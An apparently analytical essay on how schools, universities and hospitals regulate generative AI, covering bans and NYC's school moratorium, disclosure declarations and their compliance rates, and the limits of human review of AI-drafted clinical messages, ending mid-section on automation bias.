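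A university can't easily block access to generative AI, since its students work on their own laptops. The London School of Economics (LSE) instead banned a particular use, prohibiting generative AI in assessed work in 2023–24 unless a department authorised it. LSE then dropped that default and asked departments and course convenors to choose between no authorised use, limited use and full use. The change moved the decision to people who know what an assignment is meant to test, but it did not make a ban easier to enforce on an essay written at home.

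### What a ban can reach

Districts can enforce AI bans most effectively on equipment they control. In Los Angeles, a web filter called Lightspeed stops district Chromebooks from opening any site or app it categorises as an AI tool. The filter also works on a personal device if the student signs in to a district profile, but the district cannot block chatbots on that device if the student doesn't sign in.

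New York has the same gap. On 2 September, a reporter asked for a way to spot AI writing by students who cheat at home. Samuels promised support for teachers and stressed conversations with parents. Detection software has serious problems. The moratorium therefore removes AI from school, where a teacher could watch students use it, but leaves it available at home, where teachers cannot.

AI inside ordinary software is harder to block than a chatbot's website, because it arrives as a feature of a reading programme or a test that the school already uses. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes switching off generative AI across a district as very difficult and perhaps impossible. Mamdani announced that the city would disable the AI in 38 products or drop them, but did not name them. Chalkbeat obtained the list after more than a month of requests (*NYC barred 38 AI tools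 in schools*, 2026). It included widely used reading and maths curriculums, and a chatbot that the education department had built itself. Several companies insisted that their products had none of the AI the policy prohibits. A few others had switched off the features and received permission to continue.

New York City had trouble working out what to ban because individual schools buy much of their own software, and those purchases aren't always tracked. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reports that officials at a June council hearing struggled to say how many schools used products with AI or which products those were. Officials sent schools a survey but declined to release the results. New software purchases under $25,000 now get a central review on top of the existing privacy check.

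Principals and teachers enforce the ban in classrooms. Michael Mulgrew, head of New York City's teachers' union, objected in Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) that individual educators would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software complied.

These limits matter less for young children. Few six-year-olds have their own phones, and they probably encounter generative AI at school mainly through school software, so banning it there can remove most of that exposure. New York's moratorium covers the ages at which a ban can work best, while Los Angeles has extended its block to older students, who can most easily get around it with their own phones.

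### Patient data and public chatbots

Hospital bans can be much narrower, like Nebraska's on entering patient information into public or unapproved tools.

A ban meant to protect patient data stays defensible as chatbots improve, while a ban based on wrong answers becomes harder to defend. Even if a model never made a clinical mistake, a nurse who pasted a patient's history into it would still be sending the record to a company with no agreement to protect it, and the hospital couldn't get it back. If the vendor signs the agreement that federal privacy law requires, the hospital may decide to allow the same model.

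Hospital bans also have limited reach. A hospital can filter its own computers, but clinicians carry phones, and surveys suggest that many use AI tools their employers haven't approved. Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells clinical software, surveyed more than 500 people working in American hospitals and health systems for a January 2026 report. About 40% had come across unapproved AI tools at work, and nearly 20% had used one. The company benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved tools, so its figures deserve some caution.

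An independent survey outside hospitals also found substantial early use. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners and found that 20% used generative AI in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those users used it to suggest possible diagnoses. Neither survey shows how often anyone entered identifiable patient data, which is the number a privacy officer most needs.

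A ban can make it harder to find out how often a tool fails. A nurse who uses a banned chatbot has a good reason not to report that it got a dose wrong, so the hospital may hear least about failures in tools it has barely reviewed. Giving staff an approved tool for the same job would probably reduce this problem, though the hospital would still need to check that they had switched to it.

### When waiting is worth it

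A moratorium gives up a year of possible benefit in exchange for a better decision later. A small example shows when that is a good trade. Suppose a tool will be useful for three years. With probability 0.6 it helps students, and each year of use is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it harms them, and each year is worth −12. The expected value of one year's use is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2.$$

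A district has four options, if it counts all three years equally:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to stop | $3 \times 1.2$ | 3.6 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, adopt only if the tool helps | $0.6 \times 2 \times 10$ | 12 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | $2 \times 1.2$ | 2.4 |
| Adopt now, learn the truth from use, stop after a year if it harms | $1.2 + 0.6 \times 2 \times 10$ | 13.2 |

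Waiting a year is worth a lot if the district learns something in that time, but it is worse than adopting at once if the district learns nothing. The difference between the two, 9.6, is the value of the information.

The best option in the table is to adopt the tool, watch it and stop if necessary. This beats waiting because the first year of use has a positive expected value and the district learns as much as it would by waiting. The option fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct later. But it assumes that the district can stop using the tool and that the harm will stop when it does.

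Now suppose a year with a harmful tool also leaves lasting damage, worth a further loss of $H$. A child who didn't learn to read properly in first grade may struggle for years after the school has dropped the software. The value of adopting and watching falls to

$$13.2 - 0.4H,$$

which is less than 12 as soon as $H$ is greater than 3. In this example, lasting damage equal to a quarter of one year's harm is enough to make waiting the better choice.

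Waiting can also do lasting damage. If the tool would have helped a struggling reader at the right age, the lost year may set that reader back later, an extra loss of $L$. This loss applies only if the tool is good, so waiting is now worth $12 - 0.6L$, and the district should wait only if $0.4H - 0.6L$ is greater than 1.2. If the district considers only one of these losses, either policy can look clearly right, depending on which loss it leaves out.

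A pilot can get most of the benefit of both approaches. Suppose $H$ is 20 and $L$ is zero. Adopting everywhere and watching is worth 5.2, while a pilot with 5% of students that reveals the truth is worth

$$12 + 0.05 \times (1.2 - 0.4 \times 20) = 11.66.$$

Somebody usually has to use a tool before anyone can learn about it, and a pilot is nearly as good as knowing the truth in advance. A pilot has this value only if it shows how the tool works for the students whom the decision will affect.

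### The case for New York's moratorium

Supporters put the burden of proof on those who want AI in schools. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, said the state had more than a decade of evidence about smartphones before it banned them in schools, and he didn't want to wait that long to act on AI.

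Parents and teachers also worry that children will skip the effort through which they learn. Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class that was converting fractions to decimals with an AI tutor. Many students eventually got the right answers, but few showed that they understood the work, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help much. This is only one anecdote, but it shows a failure that an error rate doesn't measure, because students can learn very little from a tutor that is always right.

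Much of the protest was also about trust. Samuels said he had expected fear but found anger, along with distrust of institutions and education technology companies. The petition Haimson organised, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked the city to pause products that mine student data as well as those that students talk to.

The lack of independent studies showing a benefit is a weaker argument for a moratorium than it sounds, because it isn't evidence of harm. The wider research is also mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some studies have found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. A moratorium on all student-facing generative AI stops both uses.

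### The case against

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, called the moratorium a "blanket" ban "without exceptions" and said it was the wrong decision. He gave the examples of teachers using AI to prepare lessons that parents can use at home, or to get faster feedback on classroom work. But the policy has exceptions, and teachers can still plan lessons with AI. Dan Weisberg, a former deputy chancellor, had argued that AI can help teachers find students who have fallen behind and design extra instruction for them. His argument, too, is mostly about teachers' use of AI, which the moratorium largely does not restrict.

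The better objection is that a ban can take away a tool that already works for some students. Eight days before classes began, the mayor's adviser said that the AI in Amira, a digital reading tutor used in 222 city schools, would be switched off. If Amira was helping some of those schools' students, they lost that help though no one had shown that it was harming them. Families who can pay for a human or AI tutor can replace it at home, but poorer families often can't. Principals also complained about the timing. One in Manhattan said that the school had set its budget and chosen its programmes before the July purchasing freeze.

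Banks argued in 2023 that students will work in a world full of AI. That is a reason to teach teenagers about it, but a weaker reason to teach eight-year-olds, who won't look for jobs until the present tools are long gone. Mamdani's policy is roughly in line with this distinction, since it gives high schools lessons and pilots.

Critics on the other side want a longer pause. The Class Size Matters release *Parents, teachers, students and advocates rally at City Hall* describes a letter in which more than 200 groups and experts call for a five-year pause, and candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year one. In the example above, a three-year wait is worth nothing because the tool's useful life would be over. Real schools will still be teaching in three years, but by then companies will probably have replaced the products that the first year's evidence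 covered. A longer moratorium becomes a ban unless it includes a plan to keep producing evidence.

### Can the pilots produce the evidence?

The pilots are in grades 9 to 12, but the moratorium the city must reconsider covers 2-K to grade 8. Finding that a fifteen-year-old writes better after 15 minutes a week with Quill would be little help in deciding whether a seven-year-old should learn to read with an AI tutor. The worry about young children is that they haven't yet built the skills a teenager brings to the exercise, so results from teenagers can't be applied to them.

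Comparing this year's younger students with last year's wouldn't isolate the moratorium's effect, because the city introduced limits on screen time at the same time. A change in reading scores could come from either policy. The city also has little reliable data on how much its schools used AI before the moratorium. If a school's students barely used it, taking it away would change almost nothing, and an evaluator who didn't know that might conclude that AI makes no difference.

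For high schools the prospects are better, and the number of students isn't the main obstacle. If the 50,000 places were full and evenly divided, each pilot would have 10,000 students. Suppose an evaluator compared them with 10,000 similar students in classes of 25. Students in the same class tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an independent student would. The usual correction divides the sample by

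$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the class size and $\rho$ measures how alike classmates are. With $\rho = 0.2$, the correction is 5.8, and 10,000 students count as about 1,720. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely students' scores vary. That is a small effect, although 15 minutes of practice a week may well have a smaller one.

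A more serious problem is that high schools choose whether to apply for the pilots, and the district reviews each application case by case. Schools that apply probably have keener teachers and better-organised technology, so their students might have improved more even without the pilot. A lottery would easily fix this. If a school has ten suitable classes and may enter only five, the district could draw the five at random and compare them with the rest. It could also give both groups the same test at the end, without AI, to measure what students had learned rather than what they could produce with help.

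New York City Public Schools has so far announced no comparison group or test for what it calls its "limited evaluation plan". AIM for NYC, the coalition that campaigned for the moratorium, complains that the policy lacks metrics for evaluating tools. Its petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots*, objects to using students as "guinea pigs" for technology companies. Parents can reasonably refuse to enter their children in an experiment. But if the city cancelled the pilots, it would lose the main source of new evidence it controls on what these tools do for students. A badly designed pilot would expose students to the same risks as a well-designed one and produce much less information.

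In terms of the earlier example, suppose the evaluation gives the right verdict with probability $q$, whether the tool is good or bad, and the district follows it. Waiting is then worth

$$2\,[\,0.6q \times 10 - 0.4(1-q)\times 12\,] = 21.6q - 9.6.$$

An evaluation that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth 7.68, compared with 12 if the evaluation is always right and 2.4 if the district learns nothing. An evaluation that is right only about 56% of the time adds nothing, because the district would do just as well to adopt the tool whatever the result. A comparison between enthusiastic volunteers and everyone else could easily be that unreliable.

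The April deadline makes this harder because the report can't include a full year of results or show whether students kept what they learned. At 15 minutes a week, a student who started in September would have used Quill for about seven hours by April.

The district could still use the pilots to find out quickly how often the tools are wrong, which is a simpler question. If teachers checked a random sample of 3,000 exchanges and found no serious errors, the district could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below 0.1% for that version of the tool and those students. If they found errors, they could check whether these were concentrated among weaker readers or in one part of the maths course. Pilots are unusually well suited to collecting this information because trained teachers are in the room.

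The city needs a separate study to gather evidence on the younger grades. It could allow a small trial in a few middle schools, with parents' consent and a lottery for places, or pay for an independent study in a district that still allows the tools. Otherwise, it will have learned hardly anything new about the children the moratorium covers by the time the moratorium comes up for renewal, though it will know more about teenagers than it did in September.

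## Disclosure rules

A disclosure rule lets people use AI but requires them to tell a teacher, patient or reader that they did. An institution can write such a rule, as it can a ban, without knowing how often the tool fails.

Disclosure rules have two purposes. A university mostly wants information, such as which students used a chatbot and what for. This information can arrive late, but it is useful only if most people report honestly and in some detail. A hospital that tells a patient about AI is mainly giving the patient a choice, for example to ignore an automated message and ask for a nurse. The patient must be told in time to act and needs a real alternative.

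### A student declaration, step by step

Loughborough University in England has one of the more detailed procedures for students, which Illingworth summarises in four steps. Suppose an assignment brief allows AI, and a student asks a chatbot for an overview of hospital funding before writing an essay.

1. The student saves the chatbot's answers. Loughborough University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which includes a checklist that students complete every year, warns that the university may ask for these outputs as an appendix or use them in a misconduct case.
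2. The student adds a set statement to the essay, naming the tool and confirming that all AI content is acknowledged and referenced.
3. The student describes the use, including the prompts and how the output was changed. An older version, Loughborough University's *Guidance to Students on how to acknowledge, describe and reference the use*, also told students to paste in the full output. They now only have to keep it, according to Trinka's *Loughborough University AI Policy*, a software company's summary from February 2026.
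4. The student references the chatbot. The older guidance treats its answers like personal correspondence, because nobody else can retrieve them.

Students must acknowledge AI even if it only corrected their spelling, and the university treats a failure to acknowledge AI use as academic misconduct.

Illingworth says these steps have nothing to do with learning and exist to preserve evidence for misconduct investigations. That seems too harsh about the third step, since explaining how they changed a chatbot's answer could make students think about what was wrong with it. But none of the steps requires students to say whether the chatbot made a mistake. The university would learn of one only if a student happened to mention correcting it.

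Other universities ask for very different amounts of detail. Ansari found that some accept a general statement, while Hong Kong Metropolitan University asks for a list of every tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs. Without a common form, it is hard to combine what universities learn.

### How many students declare

The best-known figure on compliance comes from Chahna Gonsalves's research, published in 2025, on King's Business School in London, which put a mandatory AI declaration on its coursework coversheet. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that 74% of students did not complete the declaration. Kohli's article *Disclosure or Disarray?*, for which Gonsalves gave an interview, instead describes the 74% as a share of the students who had used AI.

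The share of students who left the form blank can differ from the share of AI users who failed to declare their use. Suppose 60 of every 100 students used AI and 74 left the form blank. If all 40 non-users were among the 74, only 34 of the 60 users would have failed to declare, or 57%, which is still most of them but well below 74%.

Gonsalves's interviews pointed to four reasons: fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the influence of other students. Some students felt that declaring AI use was like admitting to plagiarism. Gonsalves told Kohli that around 2023 the school did not clearly know how students were using AI, and that the declaration was an "exploratory step".

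LSE has better evidence of under-reporting, because it asked students on one course twice whether they had used AI. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) reports that 182 of 219 students on an operations management course in 2023–24 first said they had not. When asked again, 55 of the 182 changed their answer to yes, which raised declared use from 17% to 42%. About 60% of the students who eventually declared AI use had denied it the first time.

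Some of them may have misunderstood the question. ChatGPT and the writing assistant Grammarly were the most popular tools, and a student could easily think that a grammar checker didn't count as AI. Grades did not differ significantly between students who declared AI use and those who did not. This is mildly reassuring for students who fear that declaring it will lower their marks, though it doesn't show how a marker would have graded the same essay without the declaration.

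Other surveys give quite different rates. At the University of São Paulo's law faculty, 71% of 94 respondents said they do not indicate AI use in their work, according to Ansari. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an American liberal arts college, cites an estimate that 16% of students had used AI in an exam or assignment without indicating it, while 69% had used it for university tasks, so less than a quarter of users had failed to disclose it. The lower figure is plausible because many students only ask a chatbot to explain a concept and never submit anything it wrote.

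Students often don't know what the rules require. *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 127 students who used AI whether their use complied with their university's rules. Of these, 92 (72%) did not know, and only seven said it did not comply. Students who don't know can't tell whether declaring their AI use would be routine or would mean admitting they broke the rules.

### What silence shows

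The University of Liverpool's guidance for 2023–24 treated a student's refusal to declare how they used AI as suspicious. *University Guidance on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Coulby, Saunders and Ellison, 2024) says such a student "may be attempting to hide the fact that the work is not their own". Illingworth objects that this turns silence into evidence of guilt.

The word "may" makes the clause milder than that, and refusing to answer is more suspicious than forgetting a form. However, the clause also covers students who don't cite AI, and an honest student could easily get this wrong, because the same guidance told students that they needn't cite AI for preparatory research but should declare any use in an assessment.

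How much silence shows depends on what honest students do. Suppose that 10% of the students who used AI broke the rules, and that 90% of those rule-breakers stay silent. If 70% of the honest users also stay silent, the chance that a silent user broke the rules is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7} = 0.125.$$

This is barely higher than the 10% the university started with. If only 10% of the honest users stay silent, the chance rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but results from King's and LSE suggest that real courses are closer to the first case, in which a panel should infer very little from a blank form.

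Liverpool has since removed the clause. *University Guidance on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Saunders, Ellison and colleagues, 2025), the guidance for 2025–26, requires students to cite AI content that they use directly and to declare other uses, but lets departments decide the format of the declaration. This is fairer to students who stay silent, though they may face a different format in each department.

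### The cost of disclosing

People have some reason to expect that disclosing AI use will count against them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments, and in all of them people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, and investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use.

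Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to legitimacy, meaning that people see work done with AI as less proper.

Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is. Let $D$ be the cost of disclosing, $E$ the cost of exposure by someone else, and $p$ the chance of exposure. Someone who cares only about these costs will disclose when

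$$D < pE.$$

Suppose a student expects to lose 4 marks by declaring AI use and 40 marks if someone else reveals it. Declaring is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. A student who puts the chance at 5% expects to lose an average of 2 marks by staying silent, and so will keep quiet even though the penalty for exposure is ten times the penalty for disclosure. The experiments show that the exposure penalty, $E$, is greater than the disclosure penalty, $D$, but they don't establish the chance of exposure, $p$.

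The inequality also shows why declarations are bad at catching serious cheating. If a chatbot wrote the whole essay, the penalty for admitting it may be about the same as the penalty for getting caught. When $D$ equals $E$, silence carries the lower expected penalty unless exposure is certain. *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) similarly warns that declarations may mainly capture students who follow the rules. In its survey, 46.1% of students supported mandatory declarations, 35% were neutral and the rest disagreed.

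A university can try to change any of the three terms. Detection software is too unreliable to raise $p$ much without accusing innocent students. Loughborough raises $E$ by treating silence as misconduct, which may frighten honest students who are unsure of the rules. Lowering $D$ looks more promising. The legal scholar Jeannie Marie Paterson told Kohli that a declaration should not be the only basis for punishing a student, since doing so would reward students who lie. *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026), a post on Loughborough University's own blog, recommends that universities separate declarations from automatic suspicion. None of these changes will persuade a student to admit to serious cheating unless the university is also willing to forgive it.

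A loss of trust may be appropriate when disclosure is meant to give someone a choice. If AI grading is less reliable, students ought to trust it less. The experiments show that disclosure lowers trust, but not whether the drop matches any difference in reliability.

### Telling patients

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. The messages must include a notice that AI generated them and clear instructions for contacting a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. The law doesn't cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills.

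The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. If a clinic's system automatically sends an AI-written message telling a patient that a potassium result is slightly high, the message must include the notice and the contact instructions, but neither is required if a nurse reads the message before sending it. Nebraska's policy on AI-drafted clinical notes works similarly.

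The exemption for messages a clinician has reviewed is defensible, because the clinician can answer for them and patients might stop noticing a label that appeared on everything. But without a label, the patient can't tell whether the nurse wrote the message, carefully corrected an AI draft or only glanced at it. Clinics that worry a label would reduce patients' trust also have a reason to review messages instead of labelling them, so the law may work mostly as an incentive for human review. Its value then depends on how reliably clinicians catch errors.

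Mount Sinai, a New York health system, decides tool by tool whether to tell patients about AI used in their care. Under its *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025), an internal office first determines whether a tool requires the patient's consent. If it does, the office changes the consent form or writes a new one. If it doesn't, the relevant department or committee considers whether to notify patients anyway. The notice can be written, spoken (and recorded in the patient's file), or posted on a sign or the health system's website.

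These kinds of notice give patients very different amounts of choice. A patient who hears about a tool at the start of an appointment can object, as the Kansas template expects, but few people will read a hospital's website before seeing a doctor. Mount Sinai also requires staff who publish or distribute AI-generated content to get a supervisor's approval and make clear that AI generated it. This labelling clause appears in a passage about intellectual property, so it is unclear how far it applies to messages to individual patients.

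Experiments on medical advice suggest that labels affect trust without helping people judge accuracy. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues in which participants rated AI-generated medical answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, but placed more trust in answers attributed to doctors. Labelling an answer as coming from a doctor assisted by AI brought no significant improvement. According to the study's title, people overtrust AI-generated medical advice despite its low accuracy. Rating answers in an experiment differs from deciding whether to follow your own clinic's advice, but a patient reading a portal message probably can't check its accuracy any better than the participants could.

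A longer notice might help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that not every AI disclosure produced the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann describe. About two-thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted to be able to open the details. A hospital could link its notice to an explanation of what the tool does, who checks it and how often it has been wrong. California's requirement to tell patients how to contact a human is probably more useful than the label itself, since patients can use that information without knowing anything about AI.

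### What disclosure tells a rulemaker

To know the failure distribution, a rulemaker needs the share of cases of each type ($p_i$ in the first section) and the chance of an error in each type ($e_i$). Declarations can help estimate the shares. At LSE, students mainly reported using AI to search the literature and generate ideas, to proofread, and to check grammar and spelling. A university could reasonably begin by testing how well chatbots do those tasks.

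Even this information is likely to be biased. In *Four common arguments for acknowledging AI use (and why they are wrong)*, Salisbury and Zaphir (2025), two learning designers at the University of Queensland, accept that knowing how students use AI would help teachers. But they expect the strongest students to write pages that few others could match, average students to admit only to banal uses, and disengaged students to lie. Their prediction partly fits what Maguire and colleagues found in *Structuring Transparency*, which summarises declarations by cyber-security students in Britain. Many students described similar surface-level uses, such as editing, and few explained how AI had influenced their reasoning.

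Declarations reveal almost nothing about $e_i$, because the forms have no question about errors. A university could add one question about which AI errors students had to correct. The answers would miss every error that students failed to notice, so they couldn't give an error rate, but they might show which assignments produce the most trouble. Hospitals could record which AI-generated messages lead patients to call a human, and check those messages for mistakes.

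A yes-or-no declaration also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If a share $u$ of students use AI and all of them answer honestly, the average information in one answer is

$$H(u) = -u\log_2 u - (1-u)\log_2(1-u)$$

bits, with a maximum of 1 bit when half of them use it. Loughborough's blog cites British surveys in which the share of students using AI in some form rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025. By this formula, an honest answer carried 0.92 bits in 2024 and only 0.40 a year later.

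Whether AI use is universal depends on how it is defined, though. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, almost a third of whom said they didn't use AI in their studies at all. Their answers probably depend a great deal on the wording of the question, now that AI is built into search engines and operating systems.

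Asking students what they used AI for would distinguish cases better than asking whether they used it. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) identifies at least six ways British students use AI, from replacing a search engine to speeding up the writing of an assignment, and finds that a student often switches between them on one assignment. A useful form would have to distinguish a student who asked for practice questions from one who asked for a finished conclusion. Such a form would take longer to complete, and students who hide their use could still give the harmless answer.

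### Whether declarations teach norms

Paterson regards disclosure as an educational response that prompts students to reflect on their habits and makes overuse a little harder. On this view, a declaration could be worthwhile even if it produced poor data, much as a teacher might require references partly to teach students that sources matter.

Interviews by Mehreen and colleagues offer some support for this. Where instructors openly accepted AI, students described attributing it as routine, and one recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for attribution. In less accepting settings, students described hiding their use, with one saying, "I pretend not to use it".

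Declarations can also teach students the wrong norm. In Wonkhe's focus groups, a postgraduate whose tutors had given contradictory advice described having to sign a statement that they hadn't used AI, even though they had. A languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect marks. Wonkhe concludes that declarations penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users, but the claim about heavy users is largely a presumption. Focus groups can show that some students feel pressure to lie, but not how many do.

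Whether declaring AI use teaches students honesty probably depends on what else the instructor does. A declaration form makes acknowledging AI routine when the instructor clearly permits its use, but may teach students to give the safest answer when the rules are vague. Interviews can't separate the effect of the form from that of an instructor who is relaxed about AI. A university could test the form's effect by randomly choosing half the sections of a large course, requiring declarations only in those, and checking whether their students were more likely to acknowledge AI the following term, when nobody gave them a form.

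## Human review of AI output

A human-review mandate requires a person to check an AI output before anyone relies on it or sends it. Hospital policies depend heavily on this check, and California does not require its AI notice on messages that a licensed provider has read. The reviewer has to catch a tool's failures one at a time, so the mandate works only to the extent that the reviewer can find them.

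Mount Sinai's clinicians may never use AI to create a medical record "without reviewing the record for accuracy and completeness", and they must sign it after the review. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets a looser rule for teachers, who "remain responsible for the quality, accuracy, and appropriateness of what they produce", with or without AI.

Mount Sinai requires a clinician's signature, while New York's school rules mainly establish who is responsible for a mistake. A New York teacher who hands out an AI-written worksheet without reading it may never hear about it unless a parent finds an error. Mount Sinai's signature leaves a record, but it doesn't prove that the clinician checked the draft. Neither institution sets a minimum time for the check or tells the reviewer which parts of a draft to distrust.

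The looser wording is easier to defend in New York, because the district bars AI from grading and from decisions about students. Teachers there mostly check planning material, where mistakes are easy to fix. By contrast, other clinicians will act on a medical record, possibly within the hour. Some hospitals don't rely on the reviewer alone. UW Medicine, for example, requires approval for a tool even when a person will check its output.

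### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology, law and computer science to set out a framework for human oversight. They argue that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the overseer can act on them effectively. Someone reviewing AI drafts therefore needs time, independent evidence, skill and the authority to reject a draft.

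Reviewers are short of time partly because the tools give them more to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts and had to read or skip the rest.

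Independent evidence is anything other than the draft itself that a reviewer can check the draft against. A doctor who has just examined a patient can compare an AI-written note with what the patient said, but a doctor covering for a colleague has only the chart, and may not open it if the draft looks plausible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to an AI more often as its output becomes harder to verify.

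Few policies specify what skills a reviewer needs. New York's March 2026 guidance did so for translation, according to BK Reader, by requiring a qualified linguist to review, edit and approve every AI translation before a school sent it out. This is sensible because a principal who doesn't read Bengali can't check a letter written in it. The 98 American universities that hold students responsible for a chatbot's mistakes have no such requirement, even though first-year students are checking claims about subjects they enrolled to learn.

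Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than the rules give them. Mount Sinai says that staff must be able to override any decision an AI tool makes. But if a clinic has cut the time for each message to two minutes because AI writes the first draft, a nurse who rejects every third draft will soon fall behind. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

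### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues measured how well physicians catch errors in a 2025 simulation, which they published as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Twenty practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to fictitious patients. Four of the replies contained a significant error:

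- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of four errors in AI-generated responses. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Five caught the error involving a sick child.

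Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people per draft, sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edited drafts as properly reviewed would count those four drafts as successes.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their confidence is poor evidence that review is working, and so is a staff satisfaction survey.

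With only 20 participants, the miss rate is imprecise. If 13 of 20 missed an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The artificial setting could also have biased the result in either direction. The physicians may have been careless because no patient was at risk, or unusually careful because researchers would examine their work.

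More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than clinicians see in ordinary use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts may have caused a "vigilance decrement", a decline in attention when errors are rare. If they are right, a clinic with a better tool should expect its staff to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Counting the errors that get through

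Let $N$ be the number of outputs, $e$ the share that contain an error, and $m$ the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. Then

$$\text{errors sent}=N e m, \qquad \text{reviews per error caught}=\frac{1}{e(1-m)}.$$

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 messages. The first column uses the miss rate from the simulation and an assumed error rate of 5%. The second column is a hypothetical case with a better tool and a less attentive reviewer, and nobody has measured an 80% miss rate for such a tool.

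| | Weaker tool | Better tool (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors missed | two-thirds | 80% |
| Errors in 1,000 messages | 50 | 10 |
| Errors sent | 33 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 17 | 2 |
| Reviews per error caught | 60 | 500 |

An error rate of 5% is plausible for early tools. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2024 test in which about 7% of GPT-4's replies to simulated cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current tools may be closer to the second column.

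Patients are safer with the better tool, but review has become much less productive. At one minute a message, catching an error takes an hour of staff time in the first case and more than eight hours in the second. Eight hours would be wasted on finding one misspelt word but well spent on finding a blood clot.

So an average miss rate hides as much as an average error rate does. Review adds a fourth factor to the first section's formula for expected harm per case, which becomes

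$$\sum_i p_i e_i m_i h_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the share of errors in cases of type $i$ that reviewers miss. A reviewer could have a good average by catching every clumsy phrase and still miss most of the dangerous omissions. The hospitals that rely on review would need to know $m_i$ for the errors that hurt patients, and none of the policies described here requires anyone to measure it.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

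The physicians in the simulation had to find mistakes in a letter. Other experiments give clinicians wrong advice about a diagnosis to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

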